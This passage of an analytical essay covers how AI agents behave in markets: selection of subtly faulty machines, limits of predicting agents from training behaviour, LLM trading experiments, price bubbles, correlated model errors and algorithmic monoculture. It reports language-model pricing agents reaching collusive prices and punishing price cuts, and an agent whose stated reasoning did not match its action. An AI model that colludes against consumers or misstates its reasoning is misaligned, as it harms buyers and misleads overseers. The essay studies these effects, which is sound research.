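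Machines with very small errors can spread because the errors are hard to detect. As a machine's error gets smaller, its advantage in multiplying shrinks, but the market's ability to hold it back shrinks faster. Suppose that an error of size x gives a machine a growth advantage of x, while prices slow its growth by 20x². An error of 10 percent gives an advantage of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.20, so machines with that error die out. An error of 1 percent gives an advantage of 0.01 and a penalty of only 0.002, so machines with that error spread. If monitoring became a hundred times more effective, prices would stop the 1 percent error but not one of 0.01 percent.

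The result is a serious problem for the survivor claim, because every firm in the model maximizes profit and competition still fails to favor the machines that serve people best. But the model gives little indication of how soon faulty machines would spread. With an advantage of 0.01 percent per period, they would need about 69,000 periods to go from one in a thousand machines to half. Prices are also the only control in the model, whereas a developer can inspect software, compare it with a trusted copy, or refuse to reproduce it. Ely and Szentes point out that developers already use AI to help train AI, but those systems are still far from determining how many successors they have.

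Much therefore depends on who controls copying. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarizes a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Training and product launches mostly fit the breeder scenario. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that this is reassuring, because selection need not produce selfish systems when people control it.

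Breeding AI systems may still be unsafe. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the paper's authors work, explains that people have bred animals for traits that left human control intact. Breeding cows for milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. By contrast, developers are likely to select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode human control.

### Why a fit in training may not carry over

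Even if training produced a system that behaved exactly like an ideal maximizer, an observer might still be unable to predict its behavior in a new setting. The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy in 1976, warning that a statistical relationship that holds under one policy may not hold under another because people change their behavior in response.

For example, suppose a government has only ever cut taxes for one year at a time, by $1,000 per household. Households that plan ahead save most of the money and spend an extra $100 that year. A forecaster relying on this pattern would predict that a permanent cut of $1,000 a year would also raise spending by $100. But a household that expects the money every year can spend nearly all of it. Its goals are the same, but the relationship between tax cuts and spending has changed.

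Lucas wanted economists to use people's goals and constraints, which are more likely to stay the same, to predict how they would behave after a policy change. This is a strong argument for modeling people as maximizing agents rather than simply extrapolating from past behavior. For AI, the same approach would mean finding out what a system maximizes and calculating what it will do in the new setting. But the system may not maximize anything. It may have learned a rule that earned the best score during training and will keep following it after conditions change, like the workshop owner who charges $80 out of habit.

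*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that prediction can fail even without this problem. The paper assumes that an AI system chooses the best action according to its internal picture of cause and effect, and that this picture is correct about the results of every action in the training setting. It also assumes that an observer knows those results and the system's goal. This is an as-if model in the full sense, because the system doesn't have to contain anything that looks like such a picture.

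Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Two-fifths of the patients have healthy blood pressure, and among them A works for half and B works for all. Among the rest, each treatment works for a third. B is better overall, so the AI recommends it. Doctors then give every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Two different accounts of cause and effect fit everything the AI and the observer have seen, so the AI may stop choosing B even though B worked for every patient with healthy blood pressure.

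| Setting | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone takes the second drug, first picture | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone takes the second drug, second picture | 80% | 40% |

The patients whose blood pressure was unhealthy may differ from the others in unrecorded ways, and the training data don't include their responses after the second drug has changed their blood pressure. In the first picture, B now works for two-thirds of them and A for none. In the second, A works for all of them and B for none. An ideal AI will choose B if it has the first picture and A if it has the second.

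The observer can still infer from the training results that B's advantage over A in the new setting is between −40 and +80 percentage points. Without those results, it could be anywhere from −100 to +100. The range narrows when the new setting resembles the old one. If more than two-thirds of the patients in training had healthy blood pressure, and the success rates within each group were unchanged, the observer could be certain the AI would not choose A.

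Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90 percent of the time when a patient is healthy by that measure. Bellot and colleagues calculate that B's advantage, as the AI sees it, could be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. If nothing connects the AI's goal to the doctors' measure, the training results don't limit its choice at all.

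These limits apply to an observer who relies only on behavior. A doctor who knows how the two drugs interact may be able to reject one of the pictures, and an observer who has watched the AI in several settings can rule out more of them. But the observer has to know something about what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that some part of its environment will change, but not how, no amount of data from the original setting can rule out any of its possible decisions.

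## What happens when AI agents trade and set prices

Economists can study how AI agents behave in markets by reusing the markets they built to study people, where they already know the ideal outcome. They learn less from ordinary trading. In December 2025, about seventy employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell for them for a week. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. But to count the good deals the agents missed, economists would have to know what every item was worth to every employee.

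### Language models in Smith's market

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) replaced the students in Smith's first experiment with language models. The eleven buyers and eleven sellers had the same limits as the students, so the equilibrium was again six trades at $2. Each agent saw its own limit, the best current bid and ask, and the history of all offers. It was told to maximize its profit and never trade at a loss.

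Struski and colleagues ran ten five-round markets with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 22 agents in a market used the same model. The table gives averages for the first and last rounds. The deviation again measures how widely prices scattered around equilibrium.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Deviation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
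| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, 6.2 | $2.33, $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.1 | $1.94, $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.5 | $2.00, $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |
| Smith's students | 5, 6 | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | not reported |

Only the GPT-5.4 mini markets moved steadily toward equilibrium, and even their last round was about as scattered as the students' first.

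Four trades between the right buyers and sellers would have captured 93 percent of the possible gains from trade. In the last round, the Gemini agents averaged 4.1 trades but captured only 72 percent, so the wrong agents must often have traded. The GPT-5.4 agents also lost gains by making too few trades. They averaged 3.5, which could not have captured more than about 87 percent even between the right buyers and sellers.

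Jia and Yuan's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024) had already tested GPT-4 in the same market. The agents made five or six trades in each of the five rounds, at average prices between $2.02 and $2.20. Prices rose and fell without settling, so Jia and Yuan concluded that language models cannot learn from earlier rounds as people do. One session of 29 trades is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the later results for GPT-5.4 mini count against it.

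### Raising a bid by one cent

In each turn of Struski's market, the software picked an agent at random from those that had not yet traded. The agent could post an offer, but it had to beat the best one on its side. The agents usually improved on that offer by one cent. This puts an agent first in line while giving away as little profit as possible, but it is slow. If the best bid is $1 and the best ask is $3, closing the gap one cent at a time takes 200 turns, and the software ended each round after 300.

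GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited to accept an offer until the gap had almost disappeared, which explains why they traded so little. Gemini agents typically accepted when the gap was still about 50 cents. With GPT-5.4 mini, buyers accepted at a gap of about 25 cents, while most sellers held out. Those buyers also made larger concessions than the sellers. Nearly 40 percent of their improved bids rose by more than 25 cents, whereas over 90 percent of the sellers' improved asks fell by one cent. This may be why the average price stayed above $2 in every round.

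Holding out for a better price makes sense for a maximizer with plenty of time. The instructions mentioned a cap on the number of orders but didn't give the figure, so in the first round an agent could only guess it. In later rounds, it could have worked out the cap from the numbered turns in the history it received. Yet GPT-5.4 agents made 2.6, 3.8, 3.0, 2.2 and 3.5 trades in successive rounds, with no steady improvement. Also unlike a maximizer, the first agent to respond to the other side's opening offer almost always quoted its own price limit, at which it would earn nothing.

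Struski and colleagues admit that a cap higher than 300 might have led to more trades, but argue that a slow market is a worse market. This is reasonable, since traders lose out while they wait. But the cap is arbitrary, so the 67 percent efficiency partly reflects the cap as well as the model.

They are also cautious about the finding that the smallest model did best, because they tested only three models and did not design the experiment to study size.

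They also did not run random traders under the same rules, so we cannot say whether the language models did better or worse than chance. Gode and Sunder's random programs captured about 99 percent of the gains, but in a different market, where the software deleted all quotes after each trade. I expect random programs would beat GPT-5.4 in Struski's market, though this would need to be tested. With 300 turns, each of the 22 traders gets about 14 chances to quote, and random quotes can close a wide gap in one jump.

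### Language models against random bidders

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares the two under the same rules. In its simulation, ten households with solar panels sell electricity to ten households without them. The power company sells electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and buys it at 10, so any price in between is better for both the households selling and the households buying. In each of 100 rounds, every household submits one price. A computer then ranks the bids and asks, and all the households it matches trade at the same price.

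Agents using GPT-5 mini traded more than random bidders throughout. As in Gode and Sunder's one-round auctions, random bidders miss trades because they get only one quote. If ten bids and ten asks are scattered at random between 10 and 20 cents, only about half of the households find a match, although all could gain from trading. Whether a language model beats random bidding therefore depends partly on whether traders can submit another quote.

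A third group of bidders used a simple learning program that usually repeated whichever price quote had earned the most on average and occasionally tried another. It needed about 40 rounds to trade as much as the language model. Lotfi and colleagues then put all three kinds of bidder in one market and raised both of the power company's prices by 7 cents. The learning program did worse than random bidding, while the language model did about as well as before. But this test favored the language model, because its prompt contained the new prices. The random bidders also drew their quotes from the new range, while the learning program kept repeating quotes that had worked under the old prices.

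### The same agents under five sets of rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave the same agents the same values and costs and changed only how they traded. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. In equilibrium, three trades occur at a price between 65 and 70. The table shows efficiency in percent.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
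|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers that a computer matches | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

A model of competitive equilibrium predicts that traders will capture 100 percent of the gains from trade in all twenty cases, but it is exactly right in only one. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have seemed an ideal trader to an economist who had watched it trade only through sealed offers, but it captured barely a third of the gains in the double auction.

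When a computer matches sealed offers, an agent only has to name a price it would accept. Chupilkin's double auction requires more judgment than Smith's because each agent gets one turn per round, in random order. An agent whose turn comes early has to post an offer before it knows what others will do and cannot improve it later.

The side that posted prices received the smaller share of the gains from trade. Buyers got 84 percent when sellers posted prices and 14 percent when buyers did. Smith had seen the same disadvantage among students when he let only sellers quote prices. Chupilkin suggests that agents who post prices offer attractive ones to make sure they trade.

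Bargaining in pairs produced the prices closest to equilibrium but the lowest average efficiency, 56 percent. Only completed deals have prices, so a market can look efficient to an observer who sees the prices but not the failed deals.

GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini under all five sets of rules, which is another reason not to generalize from Struski's result about size. Aldridge argues from the success of random traders that market rules will matter even more when the traders are software with opaque goals. Chupilkin's results support this, but the model also mattered. With sealed offers alone, efficiency ranged from 64 to 100 percent depending on the model. The experiment was small, with one set of values and ten markets for each combination of model and rules.

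### Telling agents more about each other

Erdogan and colleagues kept the rules fixed and varied what the agents knew. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, and a computer paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. In one version, the agents knew the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

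Exact numbers made the results worse for several models. Efficiency fell from 95 to 64 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, 97 to 62 percent with Grok 4.7, and 97 to 78 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 94 to 92 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. For Opus and Grok, the computer still formed pairs that could have captured over 99 percent of the gains, but buyers bid less than sellers asked.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and the seller's cost is 2. If neither knows the other's number, the buyer might bid 8 and the seller might ask 4, and they trade at 6. If both numbers are public, the buyer may bid 3, expecting the seller to accept it, while the seller asks 9, expecting the buyer to pay it, so they fail to trade. Either price would have been an equilibrium, because a buyer who expects an ask of 9 does best to bid 9, and a seller who expects a bid of 3 does best to ask 3. We can't predict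 which price each will aim for just by assuming that both are ideal agents.

In a separate bargaining experiment, a buyer and a seller who knew each other's limits took turns sending messages, and the final message could only accept or reject. The agent that started also made the last offer, whether they had two messages or six. An ideal responder would accept almost any gain at that point, so theory predicted that an ideal starter would get nearly everything in both cases.

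With two messages, GPT-5.1 fit this prediction closely. Sellers received 97 percent of the gains when they started and 0.4 percent when they responded. With six messages, the figures were 75 and 33 percent. Other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, also moved from very unequal splits to fairly equal ones with more messages. An economist who saw only the two-message results would have been too confident in the ideal model.

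Exact values help agents more than rankings do when a good deal is hard to find. When two agents bartered ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models achieved larger total gains with exact values, and the tenth did about equally well with either.

### Whether AI traders create bubbles

Traders in these auctions know what a good is worth to them. The buyer of a share also has to think about what others will pay for it later. In experiments, human traders often push share prices far above any reasonable value.

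*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) studies markets for a share that pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each round with equal probability. Cash earns 5 percent per round, and after 30 rounds the organizers buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 percent of 14, so the share is worth 14 in every round. In 19 markets with people, the average price was typically about 21 away from 14. The typical gap was about 0.7 with twenty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.9 with GPT-4o.

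Other models from the same period did worse, though still far better than people. Prices rose and crashed with Grok-2, rose without crashing with GPT-3.5, and stayed well below 14 for much of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Henning and colleagues mixed six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a bubble in the third. The language models also used less varied strategies than people.

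Another kind of experiment isolates the part that forecasts play. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, asked six agents to forecast a price for 50 rounds and rewarded them for accuracy. The forecasts themselves determined the price. Apart from small random changes, it was

(20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

in one market, and

(20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

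in the other. The equilibrium is 60 in both. Suppose everyone forecasts 70. In the first market, which resembles a stock market, the price will be 69.5, so the mistake almost comes true and the forecasters have little reason to change their minds. In the second, which resembles a market for crops, farmers who expect a high price grow more and drive it down. The price will be 50.5, and everyone can see that they were wrong.

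People settle near 60 within about ten rounds in the second market but often not at all in the first. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 rounds in the second market and GPT-3.5 took about 25. Both models followed trends in the first market, as people do, but not in the second. GPT-4 converged when the prompt included its last three answers with their reasoning, but not when it included only the last one, although the agents could always see all past prices.

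One price bubble among GPT-3.5 agents ended because an agent forecast a lower price than in the round before, even though it wrote that it expected the price to keep rising. Its stated reasoning would have been a poor guide to what it did.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a similar market, where the asset is worth 60 and forecasts can go as high as 1,000. They counted it as a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for three rounds.

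- Five models produced bubbles. Four of these did so in every run, compared with five of six groups of people.
- Seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.
- GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60.

Saxena and colleagues think that moderately capable models are the most likely to produce bubbles, because weak models cannot extrapolate a trend in a sophisticated way and strong ones calculate that the asset is worth 60. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only when its reasoning mode was on. These bubbles were about as large as those people produce, but they formed more than twice as fast and took longer to deflate.

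Markets that mixed different models were even less predictable. Saxena and colleagues tested a market of six agents, only two of which used models that produced bubbles by themselves. About half of the 50 runs had a bubble, sometimes after a long calm period.

The strong models contributed to this by adapting. If five agents forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price will be about 409, and the sixth agent will earn nothing because the experiment pays only for forecasts within 7 of the price. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it stopped forecasting 60 and tried to predict what the others would do. It earned more than they did and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and the swings became smaller.

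Among such traders, an ideal forecaster would also stop predicting 60. "Ideal" can mean forecasting what the asset is worth or what it will sell for, and these differ once some traders are not ideal. Even a market of ideal forecasters could have a bubble, since a price that exceeds 60 by an amount growing 5 percent per round satisfies the equations as long as everyone expects that growth to continue. Saxena and colleagues therefore tested whether bubbles grew faster than 5 percent per round. Nearly all of Qwen3-14B's did. For OpenAI's o3, the test usually did not show faster growth, but this doesn't prove that its bubbles were rational.

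### Three ideal prices for the same two shops

Ideal models also disagree when sellers set prices, as they did about the market with two identical firms. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them $2 each and can charge only whole dollars. Each shop sells

10 − 3 × (its own price) + 2 × (its rival's price).

| Price at A | Price at B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $0 | $0 |
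| $4 | $4 | $12 | $12 |
| $5 | $6 | $21 | $8 |
| $6 | $6 | $16 | $16 |

Shops that took the price as given would end up charging their cost, $2. If the shops set prices once and each allows for what the other will charge, the equilibrium price is $4, because a shop that switched to $3 or $5 on its own would earn only $9. A single owner of both shops would charge $6.

But if the shops meet every week, $6 can also be an equilibrium between rivals. Suppose each shop charges $6 until the other undercuts it, and $4 from then on. A shop that cuts its price to $5 gains $5 this week and loses $4 in every later week. If d is the value today of a dollar of next week's profit, cutting doesn't pay as long as

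5 ≤ 4d/(1 − d),

which means that d is at least 5/9. Most businesses care much more than that about next week. With similar threats, $5 is also an equilibrium, and so is $4. We can therefore know that both shops are perfectly rational and still not know whether customers will pay $4 or $6.

### Pricing programs that learn to avoid price cuts

The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can keep prices high without any instruction to cooperate. Their programs used Q-learning. Such a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects each price to bring in the long run, given the prices everyone charged last time. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another one. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged:

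new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + d × best estimate for the next period),

where α is the speed of learning. Suppose that α is 0.1 and d is 0.9. Charging $6 forever is then worth $160, and charging $4 forever is worth $120. If a program's estimate for cutting to $5 is $170, it will try a cut. If a price war at $4 follows, the cut was really worth 21 + 0.9 × 120 = $129, so the estimate falls to $165.90. After three such attempts it is below $160, and the program goes back to $6.

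Calvano and colleagues expressed their results as a profit gain, which is 0 percent at the one-period equilibrium and 100 percent at the profit a single owner would earn. For example, if both shops charge $5, they earn $15 each, and the profit gain is (15 − 12)/(16 − 12), or 75 percent. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that the programs kept prices above the one-period equilibrium through strategies that resemble rewards and punishments. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and the punishment faded over several periods.

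High prices can also result from a mistake in learning. If a program tries $5 on a slow day, it may underestimate the profit from that price and rarely charge it again, so the error persists. If it overestimates the profit from a price, it keeps charging that price and lowers its estimate when profits are worse than expected. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that Q-learning programs that trade securities can earn more than competition would allow, either through threats or through this kind of biased learning.

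The two explanations differ in what happens after a price cut. The first shop to cut its price will lose money in the long run if threats hold the price up, but will profit if biased learning does, because its rival does not retaliate. In the second case the high price isn't an equilibrium, and no model of ideal agents explains it.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) looked for similar effects at German gasoline stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. If the software had merely estimated demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests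 the software weakened competition. The data cannot show whether threats or biased learning were responsible.

### Language models that set prices

Some economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI for pricing.

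In their experiments, two language models set prices for competing firms. After each period, each model received both prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not suggest cooperation or retaliation, explain how demand worked, or disclose that the rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the one-period equilibrium. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports the same result with a newer model, GPT-5.2, with noisy demand, and with firms that use different models.

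The wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. Prices were high under both but higher under the first, where profits were close to what a single owner of both firms would earn. The two versions described the same market and the same goal, so an ideal agent that already understood the market would have had no reason to respond differently. Many prices can be equilibria in repeated pricing, and a sentence in the prompt may help determine which one the firms reach. An observer who knew only the costs and demand could not have predicted which price that would be.

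Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. Models with the first prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars, but this alone did not show that the concern affected their prices. The researchers reset a run to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than economists can usually get about human managers, whose thoughts they cannot replace. The models also tended to respond to a rival's low price with low prices for several periods, as a threat to punish price cuts would require.

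### When a high price is evidence of collusion

Struski and colleagues warn that high prices do not prove collusion. The inference works only if agents that do not collude would reach the competitive price, and the agents in their double auctions often failed to reach it. Some researchers also treat repeated one-cent price cuts as a sign that sellers are cooperating to avoid real competition. Agents in Struski's market made such small changes all the time, perhaps only because they were imitating the offers they could see.

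The warning is sound, but Struski and colleagues did not rule out collusion in their own market either. The sellers using GPT-5.4 mini lowered their prices one cent at a time while buyers made large concessions, and those sellers might have been holding out together. The warning also applies less to Fish and colleagues, who had evidence about how the models responded to price cuts and price wars as well as about price levels.

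Whether the price in Lotfi's electricity market looks too high depends on the benchmark. When all the households used GPT-5 mini, the price rose from about 14 to 18 cents over 100 rounds and was still rising at the end. Lotfi and colleagues compare this with a theoretical equilibrium of 15 cents and attribute the rise to sellers learning that buyers would rather pay more than go back to the power company. But ten households wanted to buy at any price below 20 cents, and ten wanted to sell at any price above 10. Supply equals demand at every price in between, so 18 cents is as much a competitive equilibrium as 15. The sellers took a larger share of the gains as the price rose, but we can't tell from the price alone whether they colluded.

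A better benchmark would be the price that the same agents charge when they cannot see or respond to each other's past prices. If that price is just as high, threats do not explain the high prices. If it is lower, a researcher can test for threats by making one agent cut its price and watching how the others respond.

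## Why shared errors among AI systems do not average out

AI agents that never respond to one another can still push a price in the same direction if they all make the same mistake. Economists often ignore mistakes in large markets because some people buy too much, others buy too little, and the total is about right. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, the mistakes of the panicked firms and the misguided firms cancelled exactly. We can use basic statistics to work out when to expect this in a large population.

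### How much an average improves on its members

Suppose n agents each make an error that is zero on average and has variance s², so that s is the size of a typical error. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors. It is 0 if one agent's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if the errors rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the sum of all the errors contains s² for each of the n agents and r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

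s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding agents shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. The table gives the typical error of the average as a percentage of one agent's typical error.

| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 38% | 57% |
| 100 | 10% | 24% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 22% | 50% |

For example, 10,000 AI agents might each buy coffee for a household that wants 20 bags a year, with a typical error of 4 bags. If their errors are independent, total demand will typically be off by 400 bags out of 200,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it will typically be off by 20,000 bags, or 10%, and the percentage would be about the same with a million agents. If every agent also tends to buy one bag too many, that adds 10,000 bags to the total, and adding more agents won't reduce the excess per household.

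Hadfield and Koh apply this reasoning to AI agents that shop for people. Prices will still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to move the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero. Both conditions can fail at once when many households use the same model, because the part of the mistakes that its copies share affects the price as one large buyer's mistake would. The mistakes also won't average to zero if the agents favor a particular marketplace or if someone manipulates them.

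Errors average out only if mistakes in purchases average zero, and this can fail even when mistakes in beliefs do average zero. Suppose a gadget costs $10 and is worth $9 to each of 10,000 households. Their agents estimate its value with independent errors that average zero and are typically about $2. About 3,000 agents will overestimate the value by enough to buy the gadget, although none should. Underestimates don't offset these purchases, because an agent that estimates too low doesn't buy, which is already the right choice.

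Even if prices are right, individual households can end up with the wrong goods. But biased purchases don't always hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which AI agents' distorted choices lead sellers to lower their prices, which can help consumers more than the mistakes hurt them.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

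Models can choose the same wrong answer without being alike, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and might mislead independent people too. Whatever the cause, if a question misleads every model in the same way, averaging over more models won't correct the mistake.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested whether averaging models' answers cancels out their errors. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that called for a rough numerical estimate, and measured errors in factors of ten. Across the questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two copies of the same model and 0.59 between two different models. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by only 1.7 percent for the median model. The reduction would have been at least 74 percent if the copies'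 errors on each question had been independent and averaged zero.

On any single question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's average. Averaging removed the scatter, but the model's average was usually wrong, and every copy shared that error. This common bias on each question looks like correlation across many questions. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this tendency explained only about 17 percent of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič could use questions with known answers to correct a model's overall tendency to guess too high, but this did not remove the errors specific to each question.

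Discussion did not help much either. After two rounds in which the copies saw each other's answers and revised their own, their disagreement had fallen by 93 percent but their shared error had hardly changed, so closer agreement did not mean they were much more accurate.

Most of these models were small, but larger ones also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for models within Google's Gemini family. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.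 Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who considered it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The human figures are a fair comparison only if the questions in the earlier research were about equally hard to predict.

However many agents share an average correlation of r, their average is never more accurate than that of 1/r independent agents.

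| Systems and task | r | 1/r |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model, rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Different small models, rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Leading models from different companies, judging answers | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Nine models on a judging panel | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The errors of some pairs of models are much less correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between leading models and models with publicly available parameters was 0.07. In a market with a suitable mix of models, more of the errors could therefore cancel out than the table suggests.

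But a mixture of models isn't necessarily more accurate than its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies of a single model, yet no mixture beat the most accurate model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

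Pairwise correlations can also understate how often everyone fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1 percent. All 67 failed on only 17 problems, so the true figure could easily be 3 or 8 percent. Pairwise correlations are enough to calculate the variance of an average, but an economist who wants to know how often every trader will misjudge the same news needs to measure that directly.

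### When every firm uses the same algorithm

Firms may have good reasons to choose the same system. Computer scientists call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can lead to worse decisions even when the shared system suffers no sudden failure.

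In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. An algorithm ranks them correctly 53 percent of the time and otherwise also puts them in random order. Firms that use separate human evaluators get rankings with independent mistakes, while firms that both use the algorithm get the same ranking. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

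| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.7 | 63.3 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, they each average 63.3, less than the 63.5 they would get with two human evaluators. When the shared ranking is wrong, the second firm chooses from the same bad list, whereas a second evaluator might notice a good candidate the first one missed.

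Both firms in this example maximize profit, so an economist could correctly predict that they will adopt the algorithm. But an economist who assumed that the firms' judgments were still independent would overestimate how well they hire.

The harm in the example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than people. If the algorithm were right 60 percent of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a single shared algorithm can do better than separate ones if it combines many independent estimates of each candidate. That advantage depends on the estimates being independent, and the measured correlations suggest that combining today's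 language models would provide only a few independent estimates.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty firms looked for the same kind of employee, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. This shows that the models agree, but not that they are wrong, because twenty perfect evaluators would also agree and leave 75 percent of applicants without an interview.

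### Errors that differ between runs of one model

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this kind of inconsistency. They usually ran each model at least 30 times per question and divided its error into two parts:

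error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out completely scores 1.

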